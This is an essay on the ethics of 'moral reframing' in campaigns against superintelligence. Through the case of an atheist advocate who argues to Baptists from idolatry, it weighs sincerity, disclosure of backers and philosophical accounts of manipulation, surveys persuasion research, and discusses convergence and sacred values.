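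Advocates usually keep quiet about not sharing their audience's values because they expect to lose support if they disclose it. In *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour* (2018), a defence of reasoning from conjecture, the philosopher Baldwin Wong concedes that acknowledging one is an outsider could weaken the argument, though he thinks speakers should do it anyway. But if Dana would lose some support by disclosing that she doesn't hold the values she argues from, some of her listeners do care whether she holds them, and she is gaining their support through a mistake.

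Listeners can have bad reasons for caring what a speaker believes, though. A congregation might dismiss a sound argument because an atheist made it, and Dana may feel no duty to help them do that. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist* essays under the name Publius, so readers had to judge the arguments without knowing who wrote them. But those readers knew that the writers were hiding their names, while Dana's listeners would think they knew what she believed.

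Requiring people to offer only the reasons that convinced them would be too strict. In *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011), Schwartzman defends a principle of sincere public justification, rejecting both a stricter rule about speakers' motives and a looser rule that requires only private sincerity. On his view, Dana can talk about bowing down to machines even though that isn't what alarmed her. But if she thinks this worry couldn't justify a prohibition by itself, she should present it as only part of the case.

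According to *Micah J. Schwartzman*, a profile of his work, Schwartzman cares so much about sincerity in officials because insincere officials disrespect the people they govern and corrupt public deliberation, which leads to worse decisions. An advocate has less power than an official, so the stakes are lower, but a deceived congregation would probably be warier of the next person who came to talk about AI.

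Michael Neblo's *Motive Matters* challenges the view that a speaker's motives don't matter if the arguments are good. It gives the case of a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people. Neblo thinks such a man isn't a reasonable person taking part in public reasoning, even though others could reasonably hold the same position. Dana's motive, by contrast, isn't shameful, and she would happily explain it to anyone else. She hides it only because she expects another argument to work better on this audience. Her conduct is therefore less ugly than his, but she also has little excuse for hiding her motive.

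Dana would find it hard to stay silent about what she believes if the audience asked questions. In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Chrisman distinguishes expressive sincerity, which is roughly saying what one believes, from discursive integrity, which is roughly being ready to answer for what one says. Chrisman argues that people trying to improve political debate shouldn't neglect discursive integrity. Dana can answer for a claim about what the commandment implies. But if somebody asks her whether God will judge the engineers, she has to admit she doesn't believe it, lie or dodge the question.

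### What speakers are willing to do

Many people say they would argue from values they don't hold. In a survey by Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 73 per cent of liberals chose the conservative message for an imagined environmental workshop for more conservative people in their area.

The researchers then asked people to rate possible reasons for their choice on seven-point scales. The odds that a person had picked the liberal message fell by about 40 per cent with each extra point for effectiveness, and rose by about half with each extra point for being true to their own beliefs and values. People gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons. How strongly people identified with environmentalists didn't predict which message they chose.

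Both groups felt somewhat less integrity about using the conservative message than the liberal one. The researchers asked how comfortable, content and sincere people would feel using each message, on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference was small among the majority who had chosen the conservative message, who averaged 3.09 for it and 3.27 for the liberal one. It was larger among those who had refused it, who averaged 3.17 and 3.75. Feelings of dishonesty, impurity and self-disgust were close to the bottom of the scale for everyone.

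The participants' comments are more revealing than the averages. One participant who chose the conservative message said that not being conservative didn't mean rejecting what it said. Another thought it might work better in some communities but refused it as "too disingenuous". A third chose it while remarking that conservatives have no compassion or love of the environment. The first participant could use the message honestly, but for the third it would be close to a pretence. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla didn't ask directly how far participants agreed with each message, so the 73 per cent probably includes people who shared its values and people who despised them. Participants also had no option to use the message and add that they didn't share its values.

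Feinberg and Willer had found similar willingness in a follow-up to their 2015 experiments. Among liberals who judged the reframed argument for same-sex marriage more persuasive, 80 per cent said they would present it to conservatives. Among conservatives who judged the reframed argument for military spending more persuasive, 94 per cent said they would present it to liberals. The rest would not use an argument they expected to work, and Feinberg and Willer suspect this was because it relied on values these participants didn't endorse.

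Speakers may also argue clumsily from values they don't hold. In another follow-up, the pair tested arguments that participants had written. Liberals found conservatives' reframed arguments for official English more persuasive than conservatives' other moral arguments, but conservatives found liberals' reframed arguments for same-sex marriage no more persuasive than liberals' other moral arguments. Few participants had reframed their arguments without prompting, so each comparison rests on fewer than ten texts, and the difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

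### How listeners judge an outsider

Researchers know little about how people react when they learn that a speaker doesn't share the values in a message. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla point out that moral reframing studies have largely ignored the speaker's credibility, and that audiences may see a speaker who borrows their values as deceitful.

In the experiments, a progressive presidential candidate won more support when his message was framed in traditional terms. Participants who read that version were also told that his own principles included loyalty and respect for tradition, so they had every reason to think he meant it. The experiments therefore couldn't show what would have happened if he had seemed to be pandering.

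In the environmental experiment mentioned earlier, conservatives responded to reframed appeals largely because they assumed the source was conservative. If that is common, speakers who don't disclose their own values gain some of their support from a false impression and would lose it by correcting that impression. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving all participants the same religious argument against superintelligence, telling some beforehand that the speaker is an atheist and telling the others only afterwards.

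Wong's evidence is a speech Bernie Sanders gave in September 2015 to about 12,000 people at Liberty University, an evangelical institution. Sanders, whom Wong describes as a secularized Jew, quoted Matthew and Amos to argue that Christians should find great inequality intolerable. He acknowledged that he and his audience disagreed about abortion, and told them he was neither a theologian nor an expert on the Bible. According to press reports that Wong cites, most students kept their conservative views, but a number appreciated Sanders's sincerity and some became supporters.

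This shows that an outsider can be frank and still get a hearing, though a few students' remarks to reporters can't show how much Sanders's frankness helped or hurt him. He also had an easier task than Dana. He wanted to persuade the students of something he believed himself, that poverty amid great wealth is wrong, and he took only the scriptural support from their religion. But Dana's own objection to superintelligence has nothing to do with idolatry.

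Wong was replying to the philosophers David Stevens and Matthew Clayton, who think that politicians and philosophers should leave religious arguments to believers. In *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, Stevens and Clayton accept his account of sincerity and his further condition that speakers be open to changing their own minds. Dana, for example, would have to be open to accepting that the commandment doesn't forbid the machine. But Stevens and Clayton object that a speaker can meet both conditions and still seem disingenuous.

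Stevens and Clayton expect listeners to suspect bias in a speaker who argues from values the speaker does not hold, since the speaker openly wants to change their beliefs. For this reason, some Christian apologists will debate the existence of God with nonbelievers but refuse to debate scripture with them. A politician who announces what Christianity really teaches can sound arrogant to people who have practised it all their lives. Admitting the disagreement may make things worse, because an audience that hears "I think your belief is false, but if I held it" may conclude that the speaker does not respect the belief. Some believers also defer to religious authorities, so they may disregard an outsider's reading of a text even if it is correct. Stevens and Clayton think that Sanders benefited from the closeness of Judaism and Christianity, and that a Muslim or an atheist would have met more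 suspicion.

They present this as a practical judgment about what is likely to work, without measurements to support it. They make an exception for communities where believers who speak up might face ostracism. AE Studio's experience is consistent with their judgment. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, the team reported that Republican lawmakers were receptive when it approached them "as authentically in-group".

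Dana could therefore explain her own fear of extinction and let a Baptist who has thought about AI discuss idolatry. If Baptists who understand the issue don't think idolatry is the problem, she will find out, something she wouldn't learn by writing the argument alone.

### Disclosing who is behind the speaker

If Dana's organisation finds and pays believers to make the argument, their audiences may assume that they decided to raise the subject without prompting. The payment need not make the speakers insincere. A pastor who feared for workers' jobs before he received a grant will presumably still fear for them afterwards, and the grant doesn't make anything he says about it false.

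Listeners have a reason to care whether a group paid a minister to speak about AI, even if they trust him completely. Someone who hears ten ministers warn about AI may count ten independent judgments. But if one group looked for ministers who already agreed with it and paid all ten to speak, the number mainly reflects how hard the group looked. The listener would need to know how many ministers the group approached and how many declined.

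American advertising rules use much the same test as for silence about reasons. Under the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, people who recommend a product must disclose any connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that might affect how much weight the audience gives the recommendation. The guides cover commercial advertising, so they don't bind preachers or political campaigners, but the reasoning applies to both.

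How much a speaker should disclose depends on what the backer did. If an advocacy group paid for the hall, a line in the programme is enough, but if it supplied the words, the speaker should tell the audience. A pastor who uses the Alliance for Secure AI's sermon starters could do so in passing.

Disclosure also has to reach the people the speaker is trying to persuade. The Future of Life Institute is open about its religious grants and its link to the evangelical letter to Trump, but few churchgoers will read a funder's website. AE Studio used a footnote to tell LessWrong readers about its own stake in the research it recommended. The lawmakers had more need to know, and it is unclear from the footnote whether the team told them.

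Dana could disclose everything relevant in a few sentences: "I'm not religious. I work for a group that wants this technology banned, and it paid for me to be here. I'm afraid the machine will kill us. Your pastor thinks there are also Christian reasons to oppose it, and he'll tell you about those himself." Some of the congregation might stop listening after the first sentence, but the others would know whose reasons they were hearing.

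## Whether moral reframing is manipulation

If Dana tells the congregation everything relevant, it has little to complain about. Many advocates disclose less, and a critic might call that manipulation, which is a more serious charge than leaving something out. Applied to Dana, who doesn't believe in God and tells Baptists that building a godlike machine is idolatry, the argument would go like this:

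- Dana offers a reason that did not move her.
- She offers it because it works.
- She hides this from her listeners.
- Influencing people in that way is manipulation.
- So Dana is manipulating the congregation, and other people who use moral reframing are manipulating their audiences.

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with an example in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with good reasons. He might then exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgment. People would call most of these tactics manipulation, usually as a criticism.

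### What the charge assumes about the speaker

Speakers often give reasons other than the ones that persuaded them, and this can be harmless. A mathematics teacher may learn a theorem from one proof but teach another because students find it easier. The teacher accepts both proofs, so nobody is misled. Dana's case is harder because she rejects the belief her argument starts from.

The political theorist Keith Dowding sets a stricter standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conditions for persuasion in a democracy forbid people to appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. Dana would break this rule even if she told the congregation she didn't share their faith. So would Rawls's speaker, who suggests to believers that toleration is a limit God sets on human liberty. This seems too strict, because listeners know what the speaker thinks of the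 premise and can judge the inference themselves. But Dowding allows in *Power and persuasion* that perhaps no actual deliberation fully meets his conditions, and he uses them to judge how manipulative an exchange is. By that measure, a candid Dana is only slightly manipulative.

Dana probably does offer the argument because it works. Most of the liberals surveyed by Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla chose the conservative message because they expected it to persuade. But a speaker can choose the most effective of the arguments she thinks are sound, or the most effective argument whether or not she thinks it is sound. Suppose a consultant tells Dana that an argument based on a prophecy about the Antichrist persuades more Baptists than the argument about idolatry, but misreads the Bible. If she would switch, she never cared whether her original argument was sound.

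Moral reframing doesn't require hiding anything, so the charge of concealment can apply only to some speakers. Suppose Dana, an atheist, uses an argument about idolatry to warn Baptists about AI. She could hide her atheism, and she could also hide why she picked that argument. Even if she tells them she is an atheist, she may not mention that she chose idolatry because a survey found that Baptists would respond to it.

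Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, suggests a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it works only when listeners don't understand it and haven't agreed to it. If Dana added, "I'm talking about idolatry because I read that it persuades Baptists," she might lose a lot of support. The commandment would still mean the same thing, so anyone who changed their mind had probably been relying on the impression that she cared about idolatry.

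### Influence that listeners can't see

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum discuss advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and the use of psychological profiles to influence elections. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulators exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions.

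Most of Dana's influence is visible to the congregation, which knows that she wants a prohibition and hears her argument. If she shares the value, or says that she doesn't share the faith, the only thing hidden is why she chose the subject.

If Dana doesn't mention her own beliefs, some of her influence comes from the audience's assumption that she is a fellow Christian. People may not notice how much this affects them, but they could ask her what she believes. On this account, silence may be acceptable in a church hall with time for questions but manipulative in a video, where nobody can ask. If she falsely claims to be a Christian or hides her backer, the congregation can't easily discover the truth, so she is manipulating them.

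A religious belief isn't a weakness in decision-making. But people often trust members of their own group without checking what they say, which is usually sensible. A speaker who pretends to be a member takes advantage of that trust.

The definition also applies to personalised reframing. A campaign could have a chatbot appeal to each voter's strongest moral foundation, as in the transgender rights experiment, without telling them. Each voter would see only one version of the message and could not easily discover that it was tailored to them.

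The main objection to this account is that people also manipulate one another openly. A parent knows that a teenager is nagging for a new phone, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gregory Whitfield, who defines manipulation partly by its use of methods that "obscure and render deniable" what the manipulator intends. This fits Dana's silence, because she could say that she never claimed to be a Christian. But Whitfield's definition also requires that manipulators try to make people want something other than what they already seem to want, and most congregations have no settled wishes about superintelligence.

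### Faulty beliefs and bad reasons

Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is on something less relevant to the choice. Noggle judges this by the manipulator's own standards, so someone who passes on an honest mistake isn't manipulating anyone.

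On this account, helping believers see what their faith implies can be innocent. Suppose Dana says she isn't religious and then convinces a listener that the first commandment forbids people to revere a machine, which she thinks is a correct reading. The listener may also conclude that God forbids it, which Dana thinks is false because she doesn't believe in God. But the listener already believed in God, and Dana has said that she doesn't, so she isn't trying to plant a false belief.

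If Dana says nothing about her own view and wants people to take her for a Christian, she is trying to give them a false belief about herself. On Noggle's account this is manipulation, and so is claiming to be a Christian or letting people think she came without a backer.

Moral reframing can be a problem even when the speaker shares the value she appeals to, if she ranks that value low. Dana sincerely thinks people shouldn't bow down to machines. But if she spends the whole talk on this while thinking the danger of death matters far more, she directs people's attention to something she considers less relevant. She can avoid this by mentioning the danger too.

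Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the belief or reason is actually faulty, whatever the manipulator thinks. By that standard, whether Dana manipulates a Baptist into thinking that God forbids the machine depends partly on whether God does forbid it. Noggle's standard is more practical, since people can judge Dana's conduct without settling that question.

In the philosopher Claudia Mills's 1995 account of manipulation, manipulators knowingly pass off bad reasons as good ones, and judge arguments "not by their quality but by their efficacy" (quoted in Gorin, 2014, *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*). Dana does this if she claims to hold the belief, because she presents God's command as a reason while thinking that no such command exists. If she says she doesn't hold it, she isn't disguising anything, so she isn't manipulating by this account.

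Dana's silence is harder to judge on Mills's account. If a commandment can be a good reason for people who accept it, as Billingham's example of Charles and the Torah suggests, then Dana isn't presenting a bad reason as a good one, even though she misleads people about herself. Hiding her backer isn't manipulation on this account either, because who paid for the talk doesn't affect how good its reasons are.

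But Mills's account condemns Dana for offering a reason she believes is bad, even when she is frank about being an atheist. She does this if she thinks her argument fails because engineers can build a dangerous machine without revering it.

Gorin thinks Mills's account of manipulation is incomplete. In one of Gorin's examples, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that life would not be worth living without God, so James gives him the strongest arguments that God does not exist, and Jacques kills himself. James exploited Jacques's belief that God's non-existence would be a good reason for suicide, without passing off a bad reason as a good one. Gorin suggests that Mills would have to count this as manipulation too.

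Moral reframing often works in a similar way, because the speaker supplies a fact or an inference and relies on a principle the listener already holds. If speakers always manipulate when they use a belief they think is mistaken, then Dana manipulates people even when she tells them she doesn't share it. That is hard to accept, because they know what she is doing and can object. Exploiting a mistaken belief should probably mean relying on it without saying that one thinks it is mistaken, as James apparently did.

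Noggle's 2025 account also covers pressure. He now describes manipulation as causing people to make mistakes, either by giving them a faulty belief or emotion or by getting them to act against their better judgment. He thinks manipulative pressure works in the second way, by getting people to give in.

Appeals to loyalty and authority can easily become pressure. When Dana says that a church that takes the commandment seriously should oppose the engineers, a member who doubts her argument may go along with it to avoid looking like a half-hearted Christian. "Patriots protect American families" can do the same to someone who doesn't want to seem unpatriotic. This pressure doesn't require falsehood or concealment, so people who look only for deception would miss it.

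### Sound arguments chosen for their effect

Gorin argues that people can manipulate others with sound arguments and good reasons. He says manipulators care only about whether a reason works, so they will use a good one whenever it works better than a bad one. In a later paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons".

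One of Gorin's examples is very close to Dana's case. Jones, a presidential candidate, is very sceptical about God but quotes scripture at public appearances to attract religious conservatives. Gorin finds it plausible that Jones manipulates the people who vote for him because of the quotations. Jones still engages their capacity to reason, because the tactic works only if they infer that he is like them and treat this as a reason to vote for him.

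Jones's supporters might well vote for someone else if they knew what he believed, but Dana's listeners might still support a prohibition if they knew her beliefs, because the danger of extinction is also a reason for it. In another of Gorin's examples, people have good reasons for what they do. Green runs for president only to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. She finds out which policies are popular, argues persuasively for them and wins, then introduces emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively even if the popular policies were the right ones.

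But Green chooses arguments for their effect and hides what she intends to do with people's votes. Both are questionable, though hiding her plan seems to be most of what is wrong. If she had campaigned openly on emissions and used only arguments she thought sound, many people would call her a good campaigner, even if she had used polls to choose the arguments. An AI advocate would be more like Green if the advocate won members by campaigning for child safety and then told Congress that those members all supported a ban on superintelligence.

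The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are careless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says people manipulate others when they use a method of influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the people they influence. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he argues that manipulators don't aim to give people faulty beliefs or emotions, which are only a side effect of what they do.

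His account fits message testing especially well. A consultant who keeps the text that most increases support probably doesn't want to mislead anyone, but may not be checking whether it is misleading. Testing can also lead a campaign to better reasons, as when Engagious replaced the AI executives' warnings with an account of a real incident. Whether the firm was careless in Klenk's sense depends on whether it would also have kept a misleading passage that tested well.

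Two atheists could give a congregation the same talk, word for word, and both say they don't share its faith. One asked a Baptist minister whether the commandment against idolatry applied and cut a passage that the minister thought distorted it. The other copied the talk from a memo saying that the idolatry argument works well with evangelicals. On Klenk's account, only the speaker who copied the memo is manipulating people. The congregation can't tell the speakers apart from the talk alone, but it could ask both where they got the argument.

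Suppose a speaker picked the idolatry argument because it persuades Baptists, then carefully checked whether it was sound. On Klenk's account this isn't manipulation, because the speaker took the trouble to check. Gorin would probably excuse the speaker too. For him, it matters whether soundness influenced the choice, and it did if the speaker would have dropped a bad argument. The two may disagree if the speaker would have used the argument anyway.

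### Where the accounts disagree

The table shows whether each thing Dana might do is manipulation under each account. It assumes that she thinks the commandment forbids revering a machine and that she doesn't exaggerate how much this matters. It also assumes that when she says nothing about her own view, she wants the congregation to take her for a Christian.

| What Dana does | Hidden influence (Susser and co-authors) | Faulty beliefs or emotions (Noggle) | Bad reasons passed off as good (Mills) | Not tracking reasons (Gorin) | Carelessness (Klenk) |
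|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the value but ranks it low | No | No | No | Depends | Depends |
| Disowns the belief | No | No | No | Depends | Depends |
| Says nothing about her own view | Depends | Yes | Depends | Yes | Depends |
| Claims the belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hides her backer | Yes | Yes | No | Depends | Depends |

When a verdict is conditional, Gorin's and Klenk's accounts usually make it depend on how Dana chose the argument and whether she checked it. The hidden-influence account makes it depend on whether people could easily find out what she believes. Mills's account makes it depend on whether a commandment can be a good reason for people who accept it when the speaker doesn't.

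Claiming the belief is the only act that every account counts as manipulation. When Dana shares the value or disowns the belief, no account counts what she says or leaves out as manipulation, though she may still be manipulating people if she doesn't care whether her argument is sound. The accounts disagree most about Dana's silence and her hidden backer, which are also the easiest faults for a campaign to commit because neither requires a lie.

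In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the philosopher Shlomo Cohen reviews attempts to explain manipulation in terms of rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and doubts that any definition can capture it or settle disagreements like these. He thinks cases of influence resemble clear examples of manipulation to different degrees, with no sharp boundary. On this view, Dana's silence would be more manipulative than her candid talk but less so than her lie.

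Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence people are complaining about, and whether that feature is a problem. This helps advocates because different faults have different remedies. If Dana has let people think she is a Christian, she can tell them she is an atheist, but that won't help if she doesn't know whether her argument is any good. In that case she needs to check the argument.

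Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. If so, calling Dana a manipulator adds nothing to the complaint that she deceived people. But it isn't obvious which right a careless speaker violates if everything in the talk happens to be true. Gibert would have to name one or accept that the speaker did nothing wrong.

### Canvassers who listen

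Philosophers don't seem to have applied these accounts to moral reframing by name. Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* comes closest. It discusses doorstep conversations studied by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the abortion canvassing described earlier.

Marshall assumes that people maintain many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as keeping their place in a community. A persuader can ignore these reasons, quietly work around them, or point them out, which is rude. Marshall says that working around them is often the kindest and most effective approach, but that it is presumptively manipulative. His test for manipulation is whether the persuader misleads people and treats them as psychological subjects to be worked on instead of as fellow reasoners.

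Marshall thinks these canvassing conversations fail the test. The canvassers tell stories, or ask voters to remember a time when others judged them for being different, and they avoid expressing disapproval. So voters may think the canvassers are open-minded about the issue, when the canvassers' goal is to get voters to say things that contradict their earlier attitudes. The canvassers also don't say they have learned a technique for lowering people's resistance. Marshall cites a study that found stories to be less effective when people recognise that the stories are meant to persuade them.

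His point about open-mindedness is weaker than his point about the technique. Everyone who argues for something wants to succeed, and a canvasser can want to persuade a voter and still be willing to learn from them. But voters who think they are having an ordinary conversation would probably like to know that the canvasser has been trained for it.

Marshall's argument applies more to some audiences for AI warnings than to others. Few people believe anything about superintelligence in order to keep their friends, so Dana usually has no such belief to work around. But a politician whose allies all want to beat China to superintelligence may hold such a belief, and an advocate who quietly avoids threatening that belief would be doing what Marshall describes.

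His test also applies to the advice to ask people about their worries before making an argument. Dana treats the congregation's members as people who could be right if she asks because she might learn something, but she misleads them about her reason if she asks only to find out which commandment to quote.

### Selection, checking and a good cause

A defender of moral reframing can point out that every persuader selects reasons. A speaker with 20 minutes has to leave out nearly everything, and it is considerate to choose what will interest the audience.

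Breakey accepts that speakers have to be selective, but thinks some selection is manipulation even if everything a speaker says is true. In his example, Anna, who supports abortion rights, is discussing abortion with Bob. She avoids mentioning certain facts about fetal development because she thinks Bob would wrongly see them as evidence against her view. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Anna sincerely believes her conclusion, but she deliberately withholds something true that Bob would consider relevant, and Bob has no strong reason to expect this.

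Breakey excuses speakers who concentrate on the points they find most telling. That excuse doesn't apply to Dana if she leaves out extinction, because she finds that point the most telling. But leaving it out isn't rational manipulation in his sense, since the danger of extinction supports her conclusion. She would be engaging in rational manipulation if she didn't mention that people can build the machine without worshipping it, for fear that the congregation would stop supporting the ban.

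Listeners' expectations matter too. People expect politicians and salespeople to argue one side, so Breakey doesn't count their one-sidedness as rational manipulation. If the church advertises Dana's visit as a campaign talk, the congregation can be on guard. If it invites her to speak about faith and technology, people may expect a fair account of both sides. Breakey warns speakers to be careful when their role is unclear.

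Some people defend deliberate framing because everyone has to frame a choice somehow. A surgeon, for example, must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and the order can affect what a patient decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Dana has to start somewhere too, but that doesn't justify every reason she might have for starting with idolatry.

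A better defence is that the listeners can check the argument. Baptists probably know more about the first commandment than Dana does, and they can reject her reading of it. This makes moral reframing very different from a subliminal advertisement. But the defence is incomplete, because Gorin's manipulators also depend on their listeners' reasoning. The congregation can check whether the commandment supports Dana's conclusion, but not the facts she leaves out or the beliefs she hides.

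If a message persuades people mainly because it feels right, they may also not check it at all. The experiments described earlier leave this possibility open. Appealing to feeling isn't necessarily manipulation, since few people object to graphic pictures of what smoking does or to candidates who dress up for an interview. It becomes more of a problem when speakers use the feeling to win support for an argument they think people would reject if they examined it closely.

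The last defence is that the danger may be real. If AI could kill everyone, worrying about whether Dana misled a Baptist congregation may seem absurd. On Barnhill's definition, whether Dana manipulated them also depends partly on how dangerous AI is, because the faults a manipulator causes must be typically or probably not in the target's interest. If Dana is right about AI, a ban could save her listeners' lives, so the faults she caused may have been in their interest.

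Massimo Renzo argues that people can be manipulated even into doing what they have good reason to do, if the manipulator gets them to do it for the wrong reason. Dana thinks the right reason to support a ban is that AI could kill everyone. If she deliberately gets people to support it only out of concern about idolatry, then on Renzo's view she is manipulating them, even if the ban saves their lives.

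Most philosophers accept that a good cause can justify some manipulation. Suppose Irving, an FBI interrogator, manipulates Tonya, a terrorist, into saying where she has hidden a bomb. Very few people would say he should have let it explode. Some would say manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but saving lives outweighs the wrong. Others would say it isn't wrong at all in this case. On either view, Irving manipulated Tonya, so a good cause may excuse Dana without showing that she didn't manipulate anyone.

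Dana also has a much weaker excuse than Irving, who has already tried to reason with Tonya while she is trying to kill people. The congregation is threatening nobody, and Dana hasn't yet told it what she is afraid of. If a good cause can outweigh the wrong of manipulation, she should still first try telling people that AI could kill them, which doesn't involve manipulation.

She could also be wrong about the danger. An advocate who thinks the real catastrophe would be China building superintelligence first could visit the same church and use the same excuse to mislead its members in the other direction. If neither visitor gave their real reason for coming, the members would have no chance to notice that one was mistaken.

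Marshall thinks that even when manipulation is justified, the persuader may owe an apology to the people manipulated, who may have some reason to be resentful. If the world banned superintelligence and Dana turned out to have been right about the danger, the Baptists might be grateful to her and still want an apology.

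## Whether moral reframing respects the listener's values

If Dana had misled a congregation, an apology might settle matters. But its members could also feel slighted if she had told them everything. Suppose she says, "I'm an atheist, and I think your commandment is an old superstition. It happens to support the ban I want, though, so please act on it." She has given no one in the church a false belief about her, and on most accounts of manipulation she hasn't manipulated them. She has still treated something they hold sacred as a convenient way to get their signatures.

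In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is a high opinion of somebody's character or abilities. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding how to act, to the fact that the other is a person. Dana can't make herself think highly of the commandment, and the Baptists have no right to demand that she does. But they can expect her to treat them as people who live by it, which would mean finding out what they think it requires and accepting that it may lead them to turn her down.

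### Agreement without shared reasons

Moral reframing has a good claim to respect the listener's values. An advocate who appeals to stewardship asks Baptists to change their minds only about AI, while one who argues only from the value of future generations asks them to adopt a new morality before they can oppose it.

Advocates who use moral reframing aim for convergence, in which people accept the same conclusion for different reasons. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story about a UNESCO meeting in the 1940s where someone was astonished that supporters of opposing ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights. They replied that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

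Rawls wanted citizens to justify basic laws by reasons they could share, so that reply would not have satisfied him. Billingham notes that convergence remains a minority position among philosophers who think laws must be justifiable to every citizen. Its best-known defender was Gerald Gaus, who argued for it with Kevin Vallier in 2009 and at greater length in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). Gaus held that because laws force people to do things, a law is justified only if everyone subject to it has sufficient reason to accept it. He also held that people reason from all their beliefs, including religious ones. Ignoring a believer's religious reasons because other citizens don't share them would leave out what matters most to the believer. Each person's reasons therefore count for that person, as long as others can see why they count.

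On this view, Dana may ask what the commandment gives a Baptist reason to do. But Gaus's condition covers everyone the law would coerce, which makes it hard for a campaign to meet. A prohibition on superintelligence would coerce the engineers and investors who want to build it, and neither the commandment nor the sanctity of marriage gives most of them a reason to stop. A campaign could win over every church and union in America and still have no justification to offer them. The danger of extinction, if it is real, does give them a reason, because they would die too. An advocate who takes convergence seriously therefore has to keep making the original argument about extinction to opponents, and has little use for speeches that treat them as enemies.

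Critics of convergence also see a problem of trust, because if each group supports a law for private reasons, no group knows what would keep the others supporting it. People who share a reason at least know why their allies support the law.

### What the marriage campaign changed

On one account, the campaign for same-sex marriage in the United States is a large-scale example of agreement without shared reasons. Woodly (2018), in *The Importance of Public Meaning for Political Persuasion*, argues that it probably succeeded without changing what large majorities thought of gay relationships. In the 2015 survey figures Woodly cites, 51 per cent of respondents thought same-sex sexual relationships were wrong at least some of the time, yet 56 per cent said same-sex couples should have the right to marry. Woodly argues that activists brought new criteria for judging same-sex marriage into public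 debate by consistently using arguments that resonated with people.

Bangor Daily News' *How Maine showed marriage means the same to everyone* (2015) describes such arguments in Maine, where voters rejected same-sex marriage in 2009 and approved it in 2012. Gay and straight speakers said that marriage is an expression of love and commitment for everybody. They presented gay couples as wanting to join the institution, whereas opponents said the couples would change it. Straight supporters described how they had changed their minds, which gave other straight voters somebody to identify with.

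Couples who want to marry presumably value marriage, so these speakers shared a premise with the voters rather than borrowing their values. They pointed out that the premise also covered people the voters had left out. A parent who fears AI and talks to other parents about protecting children shares a premise with them too, but Dana doesn't share one with her listeners when she talks about God.

The survey figures support Woodly's account less than they first appear to. If the same people answered both questions, at least 7 per cent must have disapproved of gay relationships and supported gay marriage, because 51 and 56 add up to 107. The overlap could be far larger. Figures from one year also can't show how many people had stopped disapproving by then. The legal scholar William Eskridge thinks many had. He describes a "sea change" in public opinion after gay couples all over the country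 came out, often while raising children, and other Americans found that the couples' stories resembled their own lives. Some voters probably changed their view of gay couples, while others changed only their view of the law.

Leaving people's attitudes alone can harm third parties. Eskridge warns that prejudice survives court victories and shifts to other issues and groups. An advocate who wins a voter's support without disputing a prejudice may be respecting the voter, but does nothing for the people the voter looks down on. Miller did worse when he compared AI systems to immigrants, because his argument gained force from his audience's hostility to people who had nothing to do with AI.

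Convergence also takes time. Woodly (2015) compared the marriage campaign with the living wage movement between 1994 and 2004. The living wage movement won more than 120 policy victories, while the marriage campaign suffered many defeats. Woodly still concludes that the marriage campaign had much more effect on American politics, because it set out to change how people talked about the issue. For AI, this suggests that getting voters used to asking whether anybody could switch a system off might matter more than winning an early vote on data centres.

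### Whether using a sacred value wears it down

If advocates keep quoting the first commandment to win votes, believers may begin to see it as a campaign tool. Psychologists have tested a similar worry about companies. In *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values*, Ruttan and Nordgren (2021) ran seven studies with 2,785 people to find out what happens when observers see somebody use a sacred value out of self-interest. Sacred values are those, such as patriotism or protecting the environment, that people refuse to trade for material benefit.

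*Companies Undermine “Sacred” Values Like Environmentalism When Co-opting Them For Profit* (Young, 2021) describes several studies. In the first ones, everyone read the same message in favour of protecting the environment, attributed either to a company that makes agricultural equipment or to the charity Conservation International. Participants then rated how sacred they held environmentalism to be, meaning how far they saw it as something to defend under any circumstances and never to sacrifice, whatever the benefits. Those who had read the company's message rated it less sacred. In a later study, participants learned that an organisation was launching a green campaign, either for profit and publicity or because it wanted to be more sustainable. Those told of the selfish motive gave lower ratings.

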